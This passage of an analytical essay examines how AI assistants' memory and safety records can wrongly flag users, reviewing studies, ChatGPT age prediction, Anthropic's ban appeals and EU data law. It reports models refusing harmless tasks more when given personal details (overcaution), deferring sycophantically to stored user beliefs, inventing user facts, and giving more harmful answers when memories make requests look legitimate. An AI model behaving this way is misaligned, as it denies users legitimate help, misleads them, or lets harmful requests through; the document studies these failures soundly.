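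The urn model exaggerates what could happen to Tom. Its counts run away because two districts compete for one officer and the counts can grow without limit, whereas Tom's score stops rising after the first conviction. Harris County's bail schedule, which raised bail for prior convictions up to a ceiling of $5,000, fell somewhere between the urn model and Tom's score.

### When closer checking produces new flags

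These findings apply to an AI assistant only if a company's response to a flag makes new flags on that user more likely. Closer checking is the obvious example. The sensitive filter wrongly flagged Ruth, the pharmacist who writes crime fiction, five times as often as the ordinary one, so checking her account more closely led the company to find more "misuse" on it.

The urn correction would suit her case. The company could count each flag from the sensitive filter as a fifth of a flag, or count only those that the ordinary filter would also have raised. The second version gave her a 74% chance of release each month instead of about 4%. It would not help with the flags she gets under the ordinary filter because of her job, just as discarding police records can't fix a difference in what officers choose to write down.

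Expiring old flags would do little on its own, because new flags would replace them, as in the urn. A cap, like the PSA's single point for any number of misdemeanours, would stop the count from growing but could leave her permanently just above the threshold.

An account produces no flags while service is paused, so a pause would start a loop like Tom's only if the company later treated the pause itself as a sign of risk, as the PSA does with an earlier jail sentence. A safety summary that only makes ChatGPT's tone gentler shouldn't start a loop either, unless it also leads to refusals and the company flags Ruth for asking again.

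## Experiments on language models that remember their users

In an AI assistant with memory, a language model selects what to record about the user, and the same model or another one later determines how much weight that record gets. This process has no public points table like the one for the Public Safety Assessment. Five studies from 2026 measure parts of it. Three are about personalisation in general, and two are more relevant to risk because they measure whether information about a user changes what a model refuses to do.

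### How often models invent facts about a user

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models only three facts about each of 150 invented users. One user worked as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, had just been rock climbing, and had a cat that knocked over the coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out 143,616 claims about users in the answers and judged whether the three facts supported each one. A claim counted as supported if it restated a fact or went one common-sense step beyond it. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with the model on 95% of them.

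On average, 41.6% of the models' claims were unsupported, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. About a quarter of the unsupported claims were stereotypes, such as giving a software engineer a modern, functional flat, and the rest had no basis.

Some of the tasks all but require invention, which raises these rates. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from a fact about rock climbing, and 57.8% of the claims in the home descriptions were unsupported, compared with 27.0% in the birthday present task. The rate was 39.8% for the task closest to a risk judgement, which asked what stresses the user most. When the researchers asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the same judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims.

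A model that writes a safety summary is told to record facts, so its task is more like answering that direct question. The higher rates are more relevant to memory systems that also save what the assistant wrote. For example, if an assistant guesses in a chatty answer that money worries keep a user awake, and the memory system saves the guess, a later model may mistake it for something the user said.

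Asking a model to check its own claims only partly solves the problem. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, while the outside judge flagged 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its own claims, and the judge flagged 43.1%. Models that flagged fewer of their claims tended to make more unsupported ones, although with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance. For most models, the self-check helped identify the model's own worse answers. A company could therefore use it to filter notes before saving them, but a low self-reported error rate is poor evidence that the notes are accurate.

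### Whether models remove old entries

Sun and colleagues also ran a small test of how memory changes over time. They started with three facts about a user, then sent the model eight messages, one per round. After each message, the model updated a structured profile with sections for observed facts, preferences, personality, demographics and predictions. They counted the inferred traits in the profile and the share that disappeared from one round to the next.

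| Model | Inferred traits after round 1 | After round 8 | Removed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.5 | 125.0 | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.5 | 121.5 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 104.5 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 19.0 | 102.5 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 13.0 | 82.0 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 60.0 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.0 | 53.5 | 4.5% |
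| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 50.5 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 27.0 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 | 23.5 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 14.5 | 15.0 | 81.6% |

The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the growth of the profiles. The test covered only two invented users, and the prompt told the models not to "remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicts them." A model that followed this instruction would build up a long profile whatever its own tendencies. The researchers consider the differences between models more informative, since all 12 received the same prompt.

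The prompt allowed a model to remove an entry that a new message contradicted, but the researchers found no case of this, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described, in round 7, visiting a big city for fun for the first time. That contradiction is fairly weak, and two users can't supply many strong ones, so the test doesn't show how a model would handle a plain statement such as "I never owned a gun".

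High removal rates don't show that a model corrects its errors well, because the removals the researchers looked at seemed to come from rewording or reorganising. A model like GPT-5.4-nano, which replaced about four fifths of its entries every round, might lose a false suspicion quickly, but might lose the user's explanation just as quickly.

The researchers counted all inferred traits together, which is the main gap in the evidence on whether a user's apparent risk ratchets upward. A profile that grows from 18 traits to 125 may gain reassuring traits as fast as worrying ones. That growth would raise the user's apparent risk only if the system gave more weight to worrying traits or counted only those.

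### A loop between the assistant and the user

An assistant's replies can also change what the user reveals next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated this with 300 users. Each had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and disability, taken from one person's answers to a US Census Bureau survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each had 80 conversations with an assistant. The assistant ran on one of four other models, with or without access to its notes from earlier conversations.

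Both versions of the assistant wrote notes after every conversation. After every fifth conversation, the model had to guess all 24 attributes from the complete notes. The two versions therefore had the same chance to look back at the end, and any difference came from how memory had changed the conversations. The loop ran like this in one example:

1. The user mentions changing shifts while asking about something else.
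2. The assistant's notes record it.
3. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that takes the shift work for granted.
4. The user goes along with this and adds a detail, which also goes into the notes.

After 80 conversations, the models guessed 59.3% of the attributes correctly with memory and 53.3% without it. The percentages give less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. The six-point gap is modest, equivalent to about one and a half of the 24 attributes, but it was generally still growing. In a second set of runs, the gap was about as large with a memory system that overwrites and deletes old entries, but smaller with one that retrieves only a few relevant summaries.

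To test whether the loop reinforces itself, Kaneko and colleagues restarted the simulation from the fortieth conversation and edited the assistant's replies for ten more conversations. For a random group of attributes, an editing model deleted everything that stated or assumed a value. Users then revealed 37 of every 1,000 such attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes that the editing model left alone. This drop of 21 per 1,000 would have been about 9 if each deleted remark had affected only the user's next message. The loop accounts for the rest, because one remark makes later remarks more likely.

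The researchers then tried a similar set-up with eight real people, who each had 30 conversations while memory switched on and off in blocks of five. The model made its first correct guess about 31 attributes with memory on and 7 with it off, and the number was higher with memory on for all eight people. When the assistant used memory and mentioned or assumed something about them, they corrected it 5% of the time and let it pass 80% of the time. The researchers had asked them not to state their attributes and did not record which assumptions were wrong, so people may often have let an assumption pass because it was right.

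Most of the information the loop carried in the simulation was also true, so the loop is mainly a privacy problem. For risk records, how guesses got into the notes matters more. The model was instructed to record only what the user had said, but roughly an eighth of the attribute entries in the memory runs came from something the assistant had said and the user had not corrected. When such a guess was wrong, it often stayed in the notes and shaped the next round of guesses.

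Second, when users declined to talk about something, the refusal affected the model's guesses about them. In runs where simulated users could not state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those with it. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards "not insured", so its guesses became more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. The same thing happened with disability, citizenship and unemployment. If a model treated refusals to discuss violence in the same way, Ruth, the pharmacist who writes crime fiction, could look more suspicious for declining to explain why she had asked about poison.

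A short instruction not to state or assume the user's attributes, unless the user brought them up, removed most of the effect. With it, the two models tested guessed correctly 51% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% and 55% without memory, and their answers kept most of the benefit of memory. Applied to risk notes, though, this instruction would keep users from disputing a suspicion, because the assistant would never mention it. Users already can't dispute OpenAI's safety summaries, since they can't view them. Any feedback loop involving an unmentioned risk note would have to work through guarded answers and repeated questions, which this experiment did not test.

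### Stored facts that spread into other answers

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models use stored facts. They built 200 cases in which a memory from one part of life might intrude on a question about another, and 200 in which a stored belief might make the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. Another 100 cases tested whether models use helpful memories. Each case came with 4 to 16 memories, which the researchers put in the model's instructions, as several commercial assistants appear to do.

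Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for intrusion and 97% for agreement. GPT-5.2 did best, with 4% for intrusion and 59% for agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 18% and 87.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 59.5% and 100%. GPT-5.2 improved on the older GPT-4o, which had 13% and 88%, but several other recent models did worse than GPT-4o on both measures.

These are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers used a search program to find cases that made models fail, asked each question three times, and counted a failure if any answer was bad. A 53% rate therefore implies that a single answer fails between 22% of the time, if every case is equally hard, and 53% of the time, if the same cases always fail. For agreement, the range is 69% to 97%, which is still very high for questions that called for an objective answer.

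Memory caused much of these problems. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between cases, intrusions fell to between one-half and one-twelfth of their earlier rate. Turning memory off also substantially reduced agreement.

In one kind of intrusion, models sometimes applied the user's traits to another person in the question. The failure rate in cases of this type was 45%. The error resembles the mix-up in Daniel's invented case, where a safety summary recorded his flatmate's pills as his own, but it can happen even when the stored note is correct. If Daniel had once been suicidal and now asked how to help his flatmate, the model might assume that her crisis was like his.

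In some of the agreement failures, the model deferred to a user's stored claim to be an expert. Such deference could help Ruth if her memory file lists her as a pharmacist, but it would help an impostor just as much. A risk note records somebody else's suspicion rather than the user's own belief. The benchmark has no such notes, so it doesn't show whether models would accept one as readily.

OpenAI's main protection against intrusion is to use a safety summary only when it is relevant. *PersistBench* suggests that this is hard to get right. A strict filter that let through only memories closely resembling the question cut intrusions from 50% to zero, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Letting another model choose the memories cut intrusions only to 31% and raised failures to use helpful memories from 19% to 27%, with almost no change in agreement. A filter strict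 enough to keep a false note about poisoning out of answers to Ruth's work questions might also keep a true note about suicidal thoughts out of an answer to a question about sleeping tablets.

### Refusals after a mental health disclosure

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, examined whether a model refuses more often when it knows something sensitive about the user. Yildirim cites a 2024 paper by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara on models that serve some kinds of users worse than others. Yildirim also cites earlier studies in which language models reproduced the stigma attached to mental illness, including the stereotype that people with such conditions are dangerous.

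The experiment used 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a public test of whether a model with tools will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. AgentHarm also includes harmless counterparts of these tasks. Eight models received every task under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes books, films and travel, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table gives the share of tasks refused. An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase in refusals over the no-biography condition, after correction for testing several models.

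| Model | Harmless: no biography | Biography | With disclosure | Harmful: no biography | Biography | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 38%* | 46%* | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 28%* | 32%* | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 13% | 16% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | 11% | 15% | 16% | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| GPT 5-mini | 1% | 1% | 1% | 44% | 50% | 47% |
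| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 2% | 2% | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 1% | 35% | 38% | 43%* |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 48% | 57%* | 62%* |

Claude Opus 4.5's refusals rose from 28% to 46% of harmless tasks. More than half of that increase came from the bland biography, and the disclosure added 8 points. When Yildirim compared the biography with and without the disclosure, the difference in refusals was not significant for any model after correction, on harmless or harmful tasks. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a few models refuse more when they have personal information about the user, but only weak evidence that disclosing a mental health condition increases refusals further.

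The results don't rule out a small effect either. Refusals rose slightly after the disclosure in six of the eight models on each set of tasks, by about 2 percentage points on average across all eight. With 176 tasks, the significance test can't detect a rise of that size in a single model, because at least six more tasks (3.4%) would have to end in refusal, even before the correction.

A follow-up with three of the models replaced the mental health disclosure with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability". On harmless tasks, only the mental health disclosure significantly lowered task completion scores, by 3.6 points for DeepSeek 3.2 and 5.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect may be specific to mental health, but the same two drops were not significant in the main analysis, which corrected for comparisons across eight models instead of three.

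Yildirim offers several explanations for a rise in refusals. The model may treat the disclosure as a sign that the user is vulnerable, a keyword may trigger a stricter safety rule, or extra text before a task may simply change how the model weighs its instructions. The effect of the plain biography supports the last explanation, since books and travel don't suggest danger. Refusing a harmless task doesn't protect anyone, though more caution can be right when a request could hurt a vulnerable user.

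The biography was part of the user's message, and a note stored in memory might affect the models more or less than the biography did. The models date from around the end of 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the results may be out of date, particularly Claude's refusal rates on harmless tasks.

### Memories that make a harmful request look harmless

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave five models memories from ten invented users' everyday conversations about hobbies, work and plans, then sent harmful requests from existing safety tests. None of the memories was malicious. They tested each model with five memory systems, all set to retrieve three memories per request. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer.

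| Model | Without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation. A memory can make a request that the model would otherwise refuse seem innocent, for example by making it look like part of a hobby. To test this, they added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as illness, loneliness or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request, and otherwise stayed level or fell. Memory systems that stored short, abstract notes mostly did less damage than those that stored detailed episodes.

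This is an argument for separate safety notes. If the pattern holds for low mood, ordinary memories of a user's bad month could make an assistant less careful on a subject where OpenAI wants it to be more careful.

The age of the models does not seem to explain the conflict with Yildirim's results. Four of the five models here are older, but DeepSeek 3.2 appears in both studies, and it refused more harmful tasks when it had a biography and gave more harmful answers when it had memories. A likelier explanation is how the personal information related to the request. The biography was the same for every task and gave no reason for any of them, while the memory systems retrieved memories that resembled the request. The two studies also used different kinds of tasks, so a proper comparison would need to test both kinds of information on the same requests.

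Two people can send the same message and get different treatment because of what the assistant remembers about them. The size of the difference is less certain. In a harder version of the test, Qwen3-235B with one memory system gave harmful answers to 41% of one user's requests and 16% of another's. However, the researchers had tailored the requests to each user, so some users' requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful.

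### What a direct test of a ratchet would look like

Only the two studies on refusals measure anything like a risk judgement, and neither follows a user over time. The studies of change over time measure ordinary personal facts. None of the five studies tested ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the public uses them. The researchers ran the underlying models with their own prompts or with research memory systems, and even the eight human participants used a chat page built for the experiment. OpenAI did test its own system's safety summaries, but it measured whether replies were safe and notes accurate, not how long a mistaken note affects someone.

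A direct test would plant a false suspicion and measure how long it takes to wear off:

1. Create test accounts with identical histories. Give one group a false note, such as "described a plan to poison a relative", and another group a neutral note of the same length.
2. Hold the same series of harmless conversations on every account.
3. After each conversation, copy the account and ask the copy a fixed set of harmless questions that a suspicious model might refuse, such as the maximum dose of a heart drug. Then delete the copy, so that the questions leave no trace in the record.
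4. Count the conversations until the two groups' refusal rates stay within, say, 2 percentage points of each other. This is the recovery time.

The neutral note matters because Yildirim found that even a bland biography can increase refusals. If models refuse about 10% of questions, measuring the gap between groups to within 2 percentage points either way would take about 1,800 questions per group after each conversation, for example 30 questions on each of 60 accounts. It would take more if answers from the same account tend to be similar.

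Recovery from a false note could take hundreds of conversations. Suppose the note raises the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, and the gap shrinks only as accounts lose the note. At the removal rates in Sun and colleagues' eight-round test, the gap would fall below 2 points after about 12 conversations with Gemini 3 Flash and about 500 with GPT-5.5. Those rates come from a prompt that favoured keeping entries, so they can help decide how long the test should run, but they don't predict how any product would behave.

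A long recovery time would show that an early error lasts. To show a ratchet, the researchers would also have to start with clean accounts and count how many worrying messages produce the same 15-point rise. If one message is enough but reversing the rise takes 40 harmless conversations, the record worsens much more easily than it recovers. Some of that imbalance is reasonable, since a credible threat should outweigh many harmless conversations. But the planted note is false, so every extra refusal it causes is a mistake.

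Three further groups would help to explain a slow recovery. In the first, the system would stop writing new notes after the false one. If these accounts recovered faster, new notes must be prolonging the suspicion in the others. Kaneko and colleagues used the same reasoning when they edited the assistant's replies. In the second, the user would explain after five conversations that the poisoning was a scene in a novel, to test whether an explanation speeds recovery. The third would have the same false note plus a remembered mental health condition, to test whether recovery takes longer for some people.

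Outside researchers could run much of this test on research memory systems, or on Claude's memory, whose files users can edit. They could not plant a safety summary in ChatGPT or a flag in a company's classifier records. They could try to trigger one or the other with a violent short story, but would not know whether they had succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the full test on test accounts and count pauses, stricter filters and bans as well as refusals.

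## Contesting a wrong age estimate or account ban

A user who learns of a mistake may be able to contest it instead of waiting for its effects to fade. AI companies let users object to some decisions, including ChatGPT's prediction that a user is under 18 and Anthropic's bans of Claude accounts. An adult can disprove a wrong age estimate with a passport. Contesting a ban is harder because no document proves that a user is harmless.

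### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the topics discussed, the hours of use, the age of the account, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. If the prediction is uncertain or there is too little information, the user gets the more restricted version. This policy therefore restricts some adults, particularly those with new accounts, and is defensible only if they can easily get the restrictions lifted.

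OpenAI updates its age predictions, so an adult can be misclassified even after years of use. Suppose a maths teacher starts asking ChatGPT for fraction exercises every weekday at four o'clock. A new prediction could move her account into ChatGPT for Teens, the version for users aged 13 to 17 described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Resetting her category would help only until the next prediction, because she would keep making the same requests for work.

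OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. An outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, an identity document or, in some countries, both. If Persona confirms that the teacher is an adult, she gets the full version back, and her fraction exercises can no longer get her classed as a minor. Unlike an "ever flagged" rule, this leaves a permanent mark in her favour.

An adult wrongly placed in the teen version has to give up some privacy to correct the mistake. Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it, but OpenAI does receive the user's date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a user who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie. Such complaints confirm that adults have ended up in the teen version, but not how many.

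Verification is also unavailable to some accounts, according to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page. The phone apps were showing a "Verify age" option even to people who couldn't use it, so users had to open the verification page in a web browser to find out whether they could verify. Adults who lose access to the full version because of a new prediction can verify at any time. Other users have to check whether the option is available, and it doesn't appear in the settings menu for accounts already classed as adult. The teacher therefore can't use that menu to confirm her age in advance. She can email OpenAI to object to its use of her data for age prediction, but the company doesn't say what happens to such objections.

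### How often the prediction is wrong

OpenAI had published no error rates for age prediction by August 2026, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The only figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point the system classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would be about 12 million of the around 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

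The 12% figure covers only minors the system missed and doesn't directly measure how many adults it wrongly restricted. Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million weekly users under 18 and 900 million adults, and the system catches 88% of the minors and wrongly flags 2% of the adults (an invented rate). It would then put 88 million minors and 18 million adults in the teen version. If OpenAI lowered the threshold so that the system caught 94% of minors but wrongly flagged 5% of adults, 6 million more minors would get the protections and 27 million more adults would lose the full version. The real numbers would be smaller because many teenagers give their true age. OpenAI might still reasonably choose the lower threshold if most of those adults could fix the mistake in a minute, so limits on verification matter.

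For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers tried to trigger the system on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account moved to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies.

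The test suggests that an age stated in a chat either doesn't reach the system that sets the age category or has little effect on it. If so, an adult in the teen version can't expect to get out by telling ChatGPT that she is 34. But the test lasted a week, which may be too short for a system that looks at patterns over time, so it doesn't show that the system never works.

### What a selfie can prove

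Estimating age from a face is itself a prediction. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the method's reliability as low to medium and warns that, in the worst cases, software might take a 17-year-old for someone over 20 or for a child of 13 or 14. With an error of the same size, the software could take a 19-year-old woman for a 16-year-old, and she would fail the check meant to correct the first mistake.

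*Facial Age Estimation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of age estimates differs by gender, ethnicity and age. It also reports that developers have trouble testing their software near the legal age limits because they have few photographs of children. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six algorithms and found that their performance varied widely. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's.

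Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between demographic groups were falling among the latest age estimation algorithms in May 2026. The best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, in NIST's "Challenge 25" test. In 2024, the rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update.

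Those rates are of limited use to a wrongly restricted adult because they measure how often people under the legal age pass the face check, not how often adults fail it. Challenge 25 is a shop rule under which anyone who looks younger than 25 has to show a document. Many people aged 18 to 24 fail the face check by design, and the rule works because they can show a document instead. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify how old a face has to look to pass Persona's check, and it gives no results by group. Showing a document is the dependable route for a young-looking adult who has one and whose account is eligible.

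### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic reports its bans every six months. The first column below comes from Anthropic (2026), published in January, and the second from Anthropic (2026), published in July. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
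| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and Anthropic gives no reason. The share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed, which is weak evidence against one natural explanation, that Anthropic caught many more automated accounts. Bots seldom appeal, so banning many more of them should have lowered that share. The evidence is weak because somebody who runs thousands of accounts can also automate the appeals.

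Stricter enforcement may also help explain the trend. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules could slow its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that these customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. However, Anthropic doesn't link the filing to the number of bans.

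Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. One faulty detector could also have banned many harmless users at once, and Anthropic might then have reversed those bans together. If the company dates reversals by when it decides the appeal, some of the 42,000 may be for bans from 2025.

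### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

The 3.3% for late 2025 is the share of appeals that Anthropic accepted. It doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Some of those accounts belonged to bots or to people who knew they had broken the rules, but others may have belonged to harmless users who opened a new account or switched to another assistant.

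Very different error rates could produce the figures for 2026. Both columns of the table match the published totals, but the numbers of wrong bans are invented.

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 48,000 | 84,000 |
| Bans that Anthropic reverses | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals from rightly banned users, all rejected | 350,000 | 314,000 |
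| Share of all bans that were wrong | 0.5% | 8.8% |

In the left column, most wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers nearly always recognise the mistake. In the right column, about one in twelve wrongly banned users appeals, and reviewers miss half of the mistakes. Anthropic's figures are consistent with both.

The total number of bans is a poor denominator too. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were bots or duplicates (also an invented figure), the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining accounts instead of 0.37% of the total. Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban also include some that don't involve dangerous behaviour, such as opening an account from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. Reversals of those bans provide little evidence about whether its classifiers can recognise a poisoner.

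Anthropic also reviews appeals internally, through the same Safeguards team that designs its detection systems. To appeal, a banned user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than usual. Banned users can export their data themselves, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. A user accused of a serious violation may therefore be unable to retrieve the conversation that led to the accusation. People who receive only a warning can dispute it by email.

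A random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, would give a much better estimate of the error rate. If independent reviewers read 2,000 of them and found 5% to be wrong, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. They could also report a separate rate for real people, excluding bots.

### How long the records last

Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete what Anthropic concluded from it. A deleted Claude chat disappears from the user's history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. But Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven, and it doesn't say that deleting the chat shortens either period. It may also keep chats as long as it needs them to meet legal duties, resolve disputes or combat violations.

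The current rule is narrower than an older version. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* said that the company kept safety scores for seven years for all products, and did not limit this to flagged chats. The current rule applies to consumer accounts, and the seven-year period applies only when a chat has been flagged.

Keeping conversations for up to two years but scores for up to seven could be a serious problem for anyone who disputes a score. Suppose a classifier scores Ruth, the pharmacist who writes crime fiction, as a likely poisoner because of a scene in her novel. In the third year, Anthropic may have deleted the scene and kept the score, so neither she nor a reviewer could open the conversation and see that the poisoner was a character. If later decisions use old scores, this one could count against her for up to five years after the scene was deleted.

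Anthropic has good reason to keep some kind of record, because a person who plans an attack slowly may come back after a long break. Deleting the text early protects the privacy of everyone else the classifiers flag. A compromise would be to delete each score together with the text behind it, unless a human reviewer has confirmed the violation and written down why.

Similarly, OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days but can keep them longer for security or legal reasons. For age prediction, OpenAI states how soon Persona deletes a selfie, but its help page gives no limit on how long OpenAI itself keeps the resulting date of birth or age estimate.

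### What European law lets a user demand

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over records about them, whether or not a company offers an appeal. The company must keep personal data accurate for the purpose it serves, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A user can ask for a copy of her data, have errors corrected and incomplete entries completed, and in some circumstances have the data erased. While the company checks a disputed entry, she can ask it to stop using the entry for most purposes. The company normally has a month to respond to a request.

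Ruth could use these rights to ask for safety summaries and classifier scores that don't appear on any settings page. She would be better placed than the families in Allegheny County who never saw their risk scores. She wouldn't have to explain why she wanted the data, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a dentist's patient could have his records even if he wanted them for a lawsuit. But the right of access must not harm the rights of others, which can include trade secrets, and a company will probably argue that revealing exact thresholds would help attackers.

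The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with her, if she explicitly consents or if a law authorises them. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, she has the right to have a human review the decision, to give her side and to contest it.

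A company whose software only produces a score can still fall under this rule, even if somebody else makes the final decision. After a bank refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it had only produced her score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe her an explanation, because the agency could say that it had not refused the loan and the bank could say that it had not calculated the score.

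The same reasoning could cover a safety score if reviewers nearly always follow it. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the classifiers that detect violations are versions of Claude. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* stated that the company made no solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Anthropic may have meant that people took part in every ban, or that losing a Claude account was not a significant enough effect. Spending 30 seconds on each ban from the first half of 2026 would have taken 95,000 hours, the work of about a hundred full-time reviewers. That is feasible, but a court might not count a 30-second review as a real human decision.

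Whether a chatbot ban has a significant enough effect probably depends on the user. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's closures of some drivers' accounts were automated decisions, because human involvement was little more than symbolic, and that they significantly affected the drivers, who had lost their income. A programmer who earns her living with Claude has a similar argument, but an adult who spends a day in ChatGPT's teen version before sending a selfie to prove their age has a much weaker one.

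If the rule does apply, the company has to explain the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an agency's automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the agency had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

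This kind of explanation would help Ruth more than the source code. If the company told her, "Without the three flags from 4 to 9 March, we would not have restricted your account," she would know which conversations to dispute. The explanation wouldn't reveal how the classifier recognises a poisoner, but it would hint at how many flags the company tolerates.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would weaken some of these protections. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let companies refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A banned user's request for evidence to support an appeal might count as such abuse. Neither change would abolish the right to contest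 an automated decision.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires online services that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account over that content, and to say whether they used automated means. Anthropic says only some features of Claude.ai fall under this law, so a banned European user can't count on its protection.

### Can a risk score be inaccurate?

The right to correction works well for age because age can be documented. If ChatGPT puts the teacher in the wrong age category, she can prove the error with her passport.

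A risk score is harder to prove wrong than an age estimate. If a classifier gives Ruth a 20% chance of misusing the assistant and she never does, the score may still have been right, because it means that about 80 of every 100 such users will do nothing wrong. Europe's data protection authorities gave a similar example in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, in which a clinic's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. They say the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if he stays healthy, although he may have the right to add a statement with further information about himself.

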